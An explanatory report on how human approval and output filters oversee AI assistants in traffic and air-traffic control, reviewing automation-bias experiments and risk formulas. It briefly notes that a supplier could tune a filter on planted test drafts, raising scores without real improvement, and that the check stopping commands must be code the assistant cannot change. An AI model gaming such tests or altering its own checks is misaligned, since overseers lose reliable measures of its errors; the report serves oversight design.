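In the United States, the first version of the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, sets out a plan for developing assurance methods but no general rule on which decisions need approval. It separates AI that stays fixed after training from AI that continues to learn in service, and it favours starting with lower-risk uses. It also warns against treating AI as a person, so that responsibility stays with the people who design and operate it.

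An approval gate must account for whether a model is fixed or still learning, because a learning model's record of good drafts from last month may not apply to the model the operator uses today. A supplier who replaces a fixed model without notice causes the same problem, so the log must record the model version.

### Does approval make someone accountable?

Supporters of approval gates value them partly because they identify who made the decision. Li and colleagues propose sign-off, training and defined audit roles to guard against unchallenged errors and unclear responsibility. Without a named approver, a supplier can blame the agency's data after a crash, the agency can blame the model, and nobody has to explain why the signs changed.

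Critics object that the named approver may have been unable to judge the proposal. Yi points out that a person can be formally responsible without the time, information or technical means to control the outcome. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the privacy association IAPP, a commentator named Walter also warns that people do not always judge AI decisions well, partly because it is often unclear how a model reached its result.

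Suppose the motorway operator approves the detour by the bypass and a lorry strikes the low underpass. It is fair to ask why she approved the route if her screen listed the underpass height as unchecked, she had three minutes to decide, and she could have chosen the stored plan without penalty. But if the screen showed only passed checks, six other drafts were waiting, and her manager ranked staff by speed, her approval explains little about the cause. The log would read "approved, 07:48" in both cases.

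The Act offers some support for looking beyond the approver. Article 14 places the design duty on the provider, and Article 26 requires the organisation using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Yi similarly wants accountability to cover everyone from the designer who set the system's objectives to the supervisor expected to intervene. Neither the Act nor Yi settles who pays after a crash, and Li and colleagues leave legal liability to local law.

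Before an accident happens, a centre can test whether its operators catch errors when they approve drafts. It can give several trained operators drafts with known errors, on the same screens and under the same time limits as in service. If none of them finds the low underpass, the on-duty operator's approval would be poor evidence that she was at fault.

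## Do people catch the errors they are asked to approve?

Since the 1990s, researchers have given pilots, controllers and students imperfect software in simulators and counted the errors they let through. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, describe keeping a person "in the loop" as the typical "safety valve" for situations the software's designers did not foresee. The software in the transport experiments below drew routes on a map, announced events or warned of conflicts between aircraft, and none of it was a language model.

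Psychologists call it a commission error when an approver accepts a wrong proposal, and an omission error when she overlooks a problem because the software did not flag it. Automation bias covers both. An approver can also make the opposite mistake and reject a sound proposal. A measure that reduces one of these failures can increase another.

### Pilots and a route between two storms

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to change the routes of flights already in the air. The pilots came from eight major airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each used one of three versions of a planning program, with ten pilots per version.

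In the simplest version, pilots sketched a route point by point and the program worked out fuel, arrival time and suitable altitudes. The second version could also find the shortest route within limits the pilot set for turbulence and rain. The third had the same tools but proposed a route automatically as soon as it detected a problem with the original.

The program's weakness was that it treated weather forecasts as certain. On a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, it proposed an eastern route between two large thunderstorms that could have merged, although a western route was safer. The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group made the choice described.

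| Flight | Choice | Sketching only | Route on request | Automatic proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland to Northbrook | Program's route, which was reasonable | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Oakland to Joliet | Southern route, slower than the program's | 4 | At most 1 | 0 |
| Cheyenne to San Antonio | Program's eastern route, which was poor | 1 | 3 | 4 |

On the San Antonio flight, the pilots who received an automatic proposal chose the poor route most often. Layton and colleagues report no significance test for this result, and with ten pilots in a group, a difference between one pilot and four could easily be due to chance. The evidence for a difference on the Portland flight is much stronger.

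Nine of the ten pilots given the automatic proposal worked out routes on more than one side of the San Antonio storms, compared with five of those who only sketched. Several rejected the western route because moderate turbulence was forecast for the last third of the flight, then returned to the program's route without considering what would happen if the storms beside it moved. One of them later said he would have preferred the western route. A log showing that an operator opened the alternatives is therefore weak evidence that she compared them properly.

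The Portland flight shows how the screen affected what pilots thought about. Pilots sketching a northern route had to choose the next leg at a point where the direct line passed close to the storm. This made them zoom in, and several then wondered aloud whether the storm might drift. Six of the ten gave it more room. Most of the others saw a finished line on a national map and thought it looked fine. Layton and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance" a shallow explanation. They also admit that they had predicted this effect in general but did not foresee it on this flight.

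Pilots who sketched their own routes also made errors. On the Oakland flight, the southern storm looked smaller, but a route around it met headwinds, took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three of these pilots never opened the wind map. On the San Antonio flight, one went around the eastern side of the storms and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. Another chose the poor eastern route without any suggestion from the program, because he picked each leg separately and never compared whole routes.

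### Following a false instruction

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simplified flying task. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The target, gauges, map and aid were all on one screen. The researchers told the students with the aid that it could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

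Over 100 events, the aid gave a false instruction six times and failed to announce an event six times. On average, students followed 3.92 of the six false instructions. Almost a quarter of the students followed all six, and only one followed none. Students with the aid also missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Elsewhere, the report gives 65% accuracy with the aid on those events, which would mean about 2.1 misses, but the gap between the groups is large either way.

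The aid still improved the overall score. The table gives the average number of correct responses. The 6.0 in the third row follows from the other figures for students without the aid.

| Type of event | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid correct | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid wrong | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

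With the aid, the students gave about eleven more correct responses on ordinary events and about six fewer on the 12 events where it failed. This was a net benefit if every event matters equally, but if those 12 were the dangerous events, the aid made the students less safe despite the higher total. A control centre that compares only total errors before and after installing an assistant could miss such a change.

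The students followed most of the aid's false instructions even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average, they thought its instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

These were students on a short task in which nobody could get hurt. *Automation bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports that pilots trained on computerised cockpits also made such errors in simulated flights. When describing their decisions afterwards, the pilots tended to "remember" cues they had expected but that had not been there. Asking an operator whether she checked the closure register is therefore unreliable, so the centre should log whether she opened it.

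### Missing what the software leaves out

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested fully qualified controllers with an aid that detects conflicts between aircraft. When the aid was reliable, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. When it was inaccurate, they detected one particular conflict better without it. These experienced controllers showed the same weakness that Skitka found in students.

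An approval gate does little about omissions, because the operator sees only what the software has proposed. Suppose a second crash happens at junction 14 while the motorway operator is studying the draft for the overturned lorry. If the assistant does not detect the crash, she has no draft to reject. She can find the crash only by watching the cameras, which she may do less often once an assistant seems to be doing it for her. The centre therefore needs an alarm independent of the assistant, or a routine in which staff scan the cameras at fixed times.

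A draft can be correct in every sentence and still leave out a warning that drivers need. Comparing its sentences with the sources would not reveal the gap. To find it, the approver would have to list what drivers need to know about the incident and look for each item in the draft.

### Why rare errors are easier to miss

Psychologists have studied rare errors most closely in visual search. For *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools among other objects in cluttered images. People missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. This increase in misses when targets are rare is known as the prevalence effect.

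One explanation comes from signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can tell two cases apart from how much evidence she demands before she acts. Let p be the share of drafts that are wrong. To keep the total cost of her mistakes as low as possible, a reviewer should reject a draft when

A reviewer minimizes expected harm by rejecting an output when P(evidence | wrong) / P(evidence | right) > ((1 − p) / p) × (harm from a needless rejection / harm from a missed error), where p is the probability that the output is wrong before the reviewer considers the evidence.

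If half of the drafts are wrong and both mistakes are equally serious, the threshold on the right-hand side is 1, so the operator should reject a draft whenever the evidence fits a wrong draft better than a right one. In the invented motorway centre, only 4 of the 175 drafts that reach her are wrong, which raises the threshold to about 43 if the mistakes are still equally serious. She would then approve a draft with an odd junction number, because in her experience odd details are nearly always harmless.

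A missed error and a needless rejection rarely do equal harm. If a missed error did 43 times as much harm, the threshold would return to 1. But a needless rejection immediately causes the operator extra work and delay, while a missed error usually harms drivers she never meets. Her working threshold may therefore be too high for the harm at stake.

A later set of experiments, *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues, 2007), supports this explanation. When targets became rare, people could tell them from other objects just as well, but needed more evidence to report one.

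Reading a detour plan is a different task from searching an image, so the 30% figure does not transfer directly. But the incentive to demand more evidence is the same, so experiments with frequent errors may overstate how well human reviewers catch them. In Skitka's task the aid failed on 12 of 100 events, about five times the share of wrong drafts that the motorway operator sees. A better filter makes errors rarer still and may lower her catch rate, which makes it harder to estimate the risk that remains when she and the filter work together.

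### Controllers who turned down sound advice

Westin (2017), working with Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn, studied the opposite failure in *Strategic Conformance*. Sixteen controllers at Shannon in Ireland, three of them near the end of their training, first resolved conflicts between simulated aircraft without advice, and the researchers recorded their solutions. Some weeks later, the controllers returned and received what they believed was advice from a computer.

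All of the advice came from human controllers, not an algorithm. Half of it replayed each controller's own earlier solution to the same conflict, on a map that the researchers had rotated and relabelled so that the controller would not recognise it. The other half replayed a colleague's different solution. Every piece of advice would have kept the aircraft apart, so every rejection was a false alarm in the sense used for filters.

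Controllers accepted 75.0% of the advice that matched their own solutions and 56.6% of the advice that matched a colleague's. None of the advice contained errors, yet they rejected about a third of it overall. A manager in a real centre might mistake that rejection rate for evidence of careful checking. The rejections did little harm because the controllers could apply another solution, but a centre that relies on its assistant to save time would lose much of that time.

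Part of the explanation is that controllers' choices vary. In a later analysis of unaided solutions, Westin found that controllers made the same broad choices each time, such as whether to pass an aircraft in front of or behind another, but were less consistent about which way to turn and by how much. They also disagreed with one another. One reviewer's rejection is therefore weak evidence that a proposal was wrong.

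Dislike of computers explains less than one might expect about whether controllers accept automated advice. In a simulation, five experienced controllers received advice that the researchers attributed either to a colleague or to the automated system. The controllers said in questionnaires that they preferred the colleague, but they did not accept the colleague's advice noticeably more often. Five people are too few to rule out a modest difference.

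In the main experiment, controllers accepted 74.6% of the advice in complex traffic and 57.0% in simpler traffic. Westin suggests that they stopped evaluating early when they were short of time. The extra acceptances did no harm here because all the advice was sound. If busy people also become more likely to accept wrong advice, human approval would be least effective during a major incident.

Controllers took 4.7 seconds on average to accept and 6.9 to reject. The simulator ran at four times normal speed and showed the conflict on a special display, so these times are weak evidence of how long a motorway operator would take. Some trials used an approval rule and others a veto rule, both with a limit of 15 seconds. The researchers detected no difference between the two rules, probably because the controllers nearly always answered in time.

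A supplier could raise acceptance by making an assistant imitate each operator's habits. Westin warns that such personalisation can increase trust regardless of how well the system performs. An operator might then be less likely to notice a wrong detour that resembles her usual plan. The experiment could not test this because it included no wrong advice.

### From gauges to sentences

These experiments tested advice that was easy to compare with the evidence. The students in Skitka's experiment could check each instruction by glancing at a gauge they knew was accurate, yet they followed most of the false instructions. The pilots could see the weather on the same map as the proposed route. A motorway draft contains separate claims about the carriageway, the junctions, the sign numbers and the state of each road, and checking them may mean opening a ticket, a map, a camera and a register.

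Language models also supply reasons. The students' aid only indicated which button to press, whereas an assistant can add that the local road "has spare capacity at this hour". Such a sentence may stop an operator from looking further, whether or not it is true. In the air traffic test, the expert who gave full marks to a reply with made-up runway traffic may have looked no further simply because the reply was fluent.

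Other differences favour the operator. She may have several minutes to check a draft, while a gauge in Skitka's task returned to normal after ten seconds. Software can link each claim in a draft to the record behind it, which it could not do for a bare instruction. She also knows the local roads and would probably be more careful with real traffic than a student earning course credit was with the task.

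The older findings are therefore good evidence that people follow wrong advice and overlook what software leaves out, and that professionals can do both. They do not give a catch rate that a centre could use for a language model. To get one, the centre has to test its own operators on its own assistant's mistakes.

### When does adding a person help?

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone compared people, AI and the two together in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from many fields. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, tended to show gains.

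The result also depended on whether people or the software performed better alone. Combining them beat either one alone when people were better, but did worse than the software alone when the software was better. A likely reason is that a person who is less accurate overall is also poor at judging when to overrule the software.

In Skitka's first experiment, students with the aid scored barely higher than the aid alone. The aid was right on 88 of 100 events, students with the aid got almost 89 right, and students working alone got about 84. Anyone who had checked every instruction against the gauges could have scored close to 100.

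The meta-analysis measures average performance, so it does not show that control centres should remove the approver. Human approval is meant to stop a few severe errors, and a person can do that even while lowering the average. The experiments also date from before mid-2023, when few people used language models at work. To be useful, an approver needs to know something the software does not. An operator who can only reread the draft adds little and may also reject good drafts.

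### Telling people to check

The simplest remedy is to instruct people to verify the advice. Skitka tested this in a second experiment with 144 students, of whom 48 worked alone and the rest in pairs. The aid again gave six false instructions and failed to announce six events. Some students were told that they could check the aid's instructions, while others were told that they had to. A third group also had to check and received an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of all the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

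| Training | False instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| "You can check" | 3.84 |
| "You must check" | 3.31 |
| "You must check", with the two errors explained | 2.59 |

Neither the rule that students must check nor the word on the screen made a reliable difference. A motorway centre should therefore expect little from a line in its procedures or a box the operator ticks to confirm she has verified the draft. The explanation reduced commission errors by about a third compared with the weakest training, but students who received it still followed 43% of the false instructions, and it had no effect on omissions. Each student took part in only one session, so the experiment does not show whether the benefit lasts.

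### Adding a second person

In the same experiment, pairs of students made as many errors of both kinds as students working alone. One member of each pair flew and pressed the buttons. The other helped watch the screen while solving multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

This is evidence against having a colleague watch the operator work. It is weaker evidence against requiring two separate approvals, because the students shared one screen and one of them took every action. If two people each missed half of the wrong drafts, and their misses were unrelated, together they would miss only a quarter. To get close to that rate, the second approver would have to consult the sources before learning what the first one decided. Otherwise each may assume that the other has checked.

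Evidence that accountability makes people check more carefully is mixed. When Mosier and colleagues made pilots accountable for their decisions in the experiment, it had no significant effect. Pilots who reported feeling accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but this may only mean that careful pilots also feel responsible. Recording the approver's name is therefore not proven to improve checking.

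### Deciding before seeing the advice

The flight-planning experiment comes closest to testing this remedy in transport. Pilots who had to sketch their own routes thought more about uncertain weather on the Portland flight, and only one of them chose the poor route on the San Antonio flight. But they found less efficient routes on the Oakland flight. These pilots never received the program's proposal, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when people plan first and then compare their plan with the software's.

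Planning every detour twice would take up most of the time the assistant is meant to save. Instead, the motorway operator could enter only the facts on which the draft depends. Before seeing the draft, she would read the officer's ticket and select "northbound", then open the register and mark the closed roads. Ordinary software would compare her entries with the draft and highlight any differences. This would expose both the wrong carriageway and the detour over Mill Bridge, even if the draft read well. It would not help if she misread the ticket in the same way as the model.

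### Explanations, uncertainty and better displays

A supplier may offer explanations so that operators can judge advice for themselves. Westin tested a related idea with nine trainee controllers, who in some trials used a display that showed more about how the conflicting aircraft would move. The trainees understood this display better, but it did not change their tendency to accept advice more readily when it matched their own style. This result is hard to interpret because the new display also led them to resolve more conflicts by changing speed, so advice based on their solutions with the old display may no longer have matched how they worked.

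The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from showing people the software's explanations or its confidence. Neither is likely to help with a language model, because it can invent its explanations and, as with the detour over Mill Bridge, be consistently wrong.

The sketching pilots became cautious when they saw how close their route came to a storm that might move. A planning screen could show every pilot this uncertainty, for example by shading the area the storm might reach. For a motorway detour, it could mark the bridge whose last inspection report is missing, instead of giving the whole plan a score of 92%.

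The display must also make clear what kind of evidence it shows. Some of the pilots in the San Antonio case needed the current weather to choose the first leg but consulted the forecast, and seemed not to realise which they were looking at. Layton and colleagues conclude that the difference has to be conspicuous and that a label alone is not enough. They also found that more data did not necessarily lead to better decisions, so adding every available source to an approval screen could make the important one harder to find.

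### Practising on planted errors

The prevalence experiments suggest a remedy for errors that people miss because they are rare. In the 2007 study, people became less reluctant to report rare targets after a short period of practice in which targets were common and they learned at once whether each answer was right. They kept the better threshold for a while after targets became rare again and the feedback stopped. Several other attempts to reduce their reluctance failed.

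A control centre could start a shift with ten minutes of practice drafts, half of them wrong, and show the operator the answer after each one. The wrong drafts should be the assistant's own past mistakes, as in tests of a second-model reviewer. This method is extrapolated from image search, so the centre should compare catch rates with and without the practice before relying on it.

Planted errors can also measure how well people check during normal work. The software puts a wrong draft in the queue, records whether the operator rejects it and, if she approves it, stops the command before it reaches the signs. The check that stops the command has to be ordinary code that the assistant cannot change, and it must never delay a real warning.

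The centre would need a fair number of planted drafts. With four real errors a month, chance alone could make a good operator look poor. Even with 20 planted drafts, an operator who catches half of all errors would usually catch between 6 and 14. Pooling results across a team over several months gives a more reliable figure and makes it less tempting to rank individuals on a few cases.

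## How much risk remains when filters and people are combined?

The number of wrong proposals that take effect depends on how many the model produces and what share each safeguard stops:

residual errors = proposals × error rate × (1 − filter catch rate) × (1 − human catch rate on what the filter passed).

The last factor covers only the wrong drafts that the filter let through, and operators may catch a far smaller share of those than of all wrong drafts. A centre that tests its operators on every kind of error and uses that result in the formula will often underestimate its risk.

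### Two thousand drafts in a month

Suppose the assistant in the invented motorway centre now drafts 2,000 plans a month, of which 100 (5%) are wrong. The output filter flags 80% of the wrong plans and 10% of the 1,900 correct ones, which makes 270 flagged plans, 80 wrong and 190 correct. It passes the other 1,730, including 20 wrong ones.

In a test without the filter, the operators caught 60% of wrong drafts. If they do equally well on the 20 wrong drafts that pass the filter, they will approve 8 for use on the road. If the filter leaves only plausible errors and the operators catch 30% of them, they will approve 14.

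| Safeguards | Wrong plans that take effect in a month |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Operators alone, catching 60% | 40 |
| Filter alone | 20 |
| Filter, then operators who catch 60% | 8 |
| Filter, then operators who catch 30% | 14 |

In both cases, the combination lets through fewer errors than either safeguard alone. But a centre that planned for 8 errors and got 14 would have 75% more than expected.

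These figures leave out what happens to the 270 flagged plans. If the assistant redrafts them, the new versions count as extra proposals, and they may be wrong more often because the incidents were already difficult. If 30% of the redrafts were wrong, a filter that still caught 80% of wrong drafts would pass about 16 of the 81. The operators would then face about 36 wrong drafts instead of 20.

### Why the catch rates do not simply multiply

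Suppose 50 of the 100 wrong drafts contain an obvious error, such as a junction that does not exist, and the other 50 contain a plausible one, such as a detour over a bridge that closed last night. Without a filter, the operators catch 90% of the obvious errors (45) and 30% of the plausible ones (15), or 60% overall.

The filter stops all 50 conspicuous errors and 30 of the 50 plausible ones. The 20 that pass are all plausible, so the operators catch 6 and miss 14. They check as carefully as before, but the filter has already removed the errors that are easy to spot.

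Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives the general formula for this effect. His article is about software security, where one model writes code and another looks for its flaws, and it reports no new experiment. The mathematics also fits a filter and a person. Let f(x) be the probability that the filter misses the error in draft x, and h(x) the probability that the operator misses it. If the two probabilities are independent for any given draft, the share of wrong drafts that both miss is

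E[f × h] = E[f] × E[h] + Cov(f, h),

where E is the average over all wrong drafts. The covariance is positive when the drafts that are hard for the filter are also hard for the person. In the example, the filter misses 20% and the operators miss 40%, which multiply to 8%. The covariance adds 6 percentage points, and the total is the 14% that reach the road.

Ghanem also divides the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected if the safeguards failed independently. Here that gives 14% / 8% = 1.75. A ratio of 1 means the safeguards fail independently, and a higher ratio means they tend to miss the same errors. The ratio can fall below 1 if the person is especially good at catching the errors the filter is most likely to miss. For instance, operators might look up an underpass height if the screen lists it as unchecked. If they caught 16 of the 20 remaining errors that way, only 4 would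 get past both safeguards.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) uses the simpler calculation. It takes a person who identifies 80% of hazards and an AI assistant that identifies 70%, and multiplies their miss rates to get a 6% chance that both fail. It assumes their errors are only weakly correlated, but the 6% is exact only if they are uncorrelated. From the two rates alone, the chance that both fail could be anywhere from 0%, if each catches everything the other misses, to 20%, if the assistant catches nothing that the person misses.

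Operators may catch an even smaller share of wrong drafts when those drafts are rare. The filter cuts the share of wrong drafts in their queue from 5% to about 1.2%. Under the signal detection rule, the evidence needed to justify a rejection then rises more than fourfold, but real operators may not adjust that much. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a review of this research, describes experiments with road hazards and abnormal blood cells. People in these experiments became more reluctant to report rare targets only if they learned after each decision whether they had been right. Motorway operators seldom get feedback that quickly, so the centre has to measure the effect on its own staff.

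### Fewer errors can do more harm

A needless speed limit and a false "lane open" message count equally in a total of errors. To estimate residual risk, the centre has to apply the formula to each type of error separately, multiply each result by the average harm from that type of error, and add up the products.

Suppose that with one filter, people still approve 14 wrong plans a month, of which 13 cause delays and 1 sends drivers into danger. With another filter, they approve only 8, of which 5 cause delays and 3 send drivers into danger. If a delay counts as 1 unit of harm and a dangerous error as 100, the total is 113 units with the first filter and 305 with the second. The weight of 100 is a judgement, but the first filter is better at any weight above 4.

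A filter can have a high overall catch rate and still miss severe errors, because most errors are minor. The centre therefore needs a catch rate for each severe type of error, and probably a separate limit on how many severe errors it will tolerate, so that preventing minor delays cannot offset a crash.

### What an acceptance rate hides

Managers can read an acceptance rate straight from the log, which makes it a tempting measure of safety. Let q be the share of wrong drafts among those the operators see, h their catch rate and r their false alarm rate. Then

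acceptance rate = 1 − [q × h + (1 − q) × r].

The left-hand side is known from the log, but the right-hand side has three unknowns. In the motorway example q is about 1.2%, so the acceptance rate would differ by only about 1.2 percentage points between operators who catch every error and operators who catch none. A small change in how often operators reject correct drafts would hide that difference.

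The table shows three ways to reject 52 of the 1,730 drafts, each with an acceptance rate of 97%.

| How the operators review | Wrong drafts rejected | Correct drafts rejected | Catch rate | Wrong plans that take effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They catch most errors | 12 | 40 | 60% | 8 |
| They catch few errors | 6 | 46 | 30% | 14 |
| They reject at random | 0.6 on average | 51.4 on average | 3% | 19.4 on average |

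The acceptance rate can't be used to estimate the filter's catch rate either, because the approval log leaves out the drafts that the filter stopped. According to a Delta figure in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, FAA facilities around Atlanta accepted 50 of 58 recommendations from the predictive planning tool SMART. For the same reason, that figure can't be used to estimate a catch rate.

An acceptance rate of 100% is still a useful warning because, as Ghanem points out, an operator who never overrides software with a known error rate is not reviewing its output. Regular rejections don't show that the review is effective, though, since the operator may be rejecting the wrong drafts.

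A catch rate also means little without the false alarm rate, so *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) holds that rate fixed in its model of a person and an automated checker working together.

### Planting errors to measure the catch rates

A centre rarely knows which of its live drafts are wrong, so it has to use planted errors to measure its catch rate.

Where the centre plants wrong drafts affects the risk it measures. Suppose it plants 200 ahead of the filter. The filter stops 160, and the operators reject 12 of the 40 that pass. This gives the two rates the formula needs, 80% for the filter and 30% for the operators on what the filter passed. If the centre instead put the drafts straight into the operators' queue, it might measure a 60% rejection rate and conclude that its risk was much lower.

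Forty drafts give only a rough estimate of the operators' catch rate. Operators caught 12, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 47%, and between 11 and 17 of the month's 20 real errors could reach the road. To measure false alarms, the centre also has to include correct drafts of similar difficulty.

Airports already run such tests. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes Threat Image Projection, which many countries require in baggage screening. The system inserts an image of a weapon or explosive into the X-ray of a passenger's bag and immediately notifies screeners if they have found a test image. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training.

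Becker and colleagues also found that planting targets to measure people's performance changes that performance. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the ordinary images contained a T. When the researchers mixed 50 extra images containing a T into 250 ordinary ones and gave feedback on the extra images, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary images, with almost no increase in false alarms. Later experiments suggested that the extra images worked by making the target seem more common.

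In the motorway centre, 40 planted drafts would almost triple the share of wrong drafts in the operators' queue. The catch rate measured in such a month may overestimate the rate in a month without planted drafts. The simplest solution is to keep planting drafts at a steady rate, so that operators are tested under their normal working conditions.

The benefit in these experiments was largest for targets that resembled the planted ones. Practice at spotting wrong sign numbers might therefore do little to help people spot closed bridges, and a good result on sign numbers would be weak evidence of performance on bridges. The planted errors should match the assistant's past mistakes in proportion as well as in type. Ghanem adds that testers should keep the test set confidential and change it regularly. If a supplier tuned its filter on the planted drafts, the filter's score would rise without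 any improvement on new errors.

Planting errors is not clearly better than adding a second reviewer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve cancer detection compared with having two people screen each case.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a filter stops every one of 300 planted errors. Its true miss rate m could still be above zero. If the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no misses in n trials is (1 − m)ⁿ. The largest m for which this probability is at least 5% is roughly

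m = 3 / n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 trials and no misses, the miss rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence.

How reassuring that is depends on what the centre counted. If the 300 trials were planted errors, a 1% miss rate would let through about 1 of the 100 real errors each month. If they were ordinary drafts, none of them dangerous, then by the same rule up to 1% of all drafts could be dangerous, which is 20 a month. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 draft in 10,000 is dangerous, the centre would need 30,000 drafts without a dangerous one. That is 15 months of its output, and the supplier may well replace the model before then.

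One miss in the 300 trials raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%. The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use, and testing 300 rewordings of one ticket about a closed bridge gives evidence closer to that of one trial than of 300.

### From replay to a supervised trial

No single test measures every factor in the formula, so a centre needs the whole sequence that Li and colleagues recommend. Replaying recorded incidents with known outcomes gives a first estimate of the error rate and the filter's catch rate. Testers must give the software only the data that was available at the time, because a closure register corrected in the afternoon would make the morning's drafts look better than they would have been. Replay can't show how drivers would have responded to a different detour.

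In a simulation, the traffic does respond, and testers can make conditions worse on purpose. They might freeze the register, cut the camera feeds, or deliver 40 drafts in ten minutes to see whether the operators' catch rate drops sharply. Simulation is the safest place to look for failures that affect the filter and the operators together.

Shadow operation then exposes the software to live data, including delays and badly written tickets. Staff can compare each draft with what the operator on duty did, though a difference doesn't prove that the draft was worse. Shadow operation is a poor way to measure how well people review drafts, because they know their approvals have no effect.

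The last step is a supervised trial on a few signs, at set hours and with actions that staff can reverse. The centre should write down beforehand which result will end the trial. Otherwise the first dangerous error will be easy to dismiss as an exception.

Project Bluebird is following a similar sequence for air traffic control. Its partners are NATS, the UK's main air traffic service provider, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) presents the project's simulator, which combines historical and live data to reproduce real traffic around London. According to Aerospace America, NATS supplied ten million flight records, and the project planned to move from trials on historical records to live trials in 2026. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) describes the aim as the world's first live shadow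 trial of an airspace sector.

### Testing software with a trainee's exam

NATS gives new controllers a five-month basic course with objectives derived from UK licensing rules. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) adapted the course's practical exams to test two programs that control simulated aircraft. Hawk follows a decision tree of rules based on interviews with experts, while Falcon uses an optimisation algorithm to search for safe and efficient flight paths. Neither is a chat model, so the study does not measure how often language models hallucinate, but it does show what a demanding test before use can look like.

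Each program handled three half-hour exercises that its developers had not seen. Instructors watched and wrote a detailed report on each run, and a certified assessor then gave an overall grade in four areas. The assessment did not cover radio communication or human factors.

| Area | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
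| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

A pass requires a satisfactory grade in every area, so neither program passed. Falcon always kept aircraft at least the required 5 nautical miles apart sideways or 1,000 feet apart vertically. It still failed on safety because instructors expect a controller's instructions to keep aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing further, the wind changes or a pilot responds late. Hawk also maintained separation, but the assessor noted one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure that separation would last.

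The instructors' stricter standard matters because the exams were short. The rule of three is inaccurate for samples this small, but the exact calculation shows that three runs without a loss of separation are compatible with a loss in up to 63% of runs. By judging technique, the instructors found weaknesses that would have taken many more hours to find by counting near-collisions.

Hawk's improvement between the two rounds may be partly specific to the exam. Carvell and colleagues describe only three exam exercises, so the second round probably reused them, after the developers had read detailed comments on the first round. Different exercises would better test whether the new rules work in general.

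The researchers also checked the reliability of the grading and the simulation. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by software. Their agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which is well above chance but leaves room for dispute over a single run. This is one reason to have an assessor weigh several reports. The instructors graded software as consistently as people. The team also compared simulated flight paths with logs from the training college. In each exam, fewer than 8% of aircraft strayed beyond the limits the team had set, and researchers checked those by hand.

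Speed affected the result too. In *Exploring the potential of AI*, published by the air traffic service trade association CANSO, Richard Cannon of NATS explains that the team had to limit how far ahead one program planned so that it could keep up with the exam. The program then sometimes planned poorly over the long term. A centre should therefore test the version it will run in service, on the same hardware, because a slower, more thorough version may behave quite differently.

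### What a safety case has to argue

Test results can justify using a system only as part of an argument. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined environment. For the motorway assistant, the safety case might include the claim that at most one dangerous plan a year takes effect, as long as the filter can read the closure register and no operator has more than a set number of drafts waiting.

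The case then has to address causes that could defeat several safeguards at once. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) shows how much such causes can raise the risk. If ten safeguards each fail independently one time in ten, all ten will fail together once in ten billion times. But if a single cause disables all of them one time in a hundred, the risk is at least 1%, and adding an eleventh safeguard with the same weakness will not lower that minimum.

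| Shared cause | What fails together | Evidence the case needs |
|---|---|---|
| The closure register is out of date | The draft, the filter's lookup and the operator's own check | Measured delays in updating the register, and a second source for critical closures |
| The network goes down | Register, cameras and remote model | A test with every feed cut, and a fallback stored on site |
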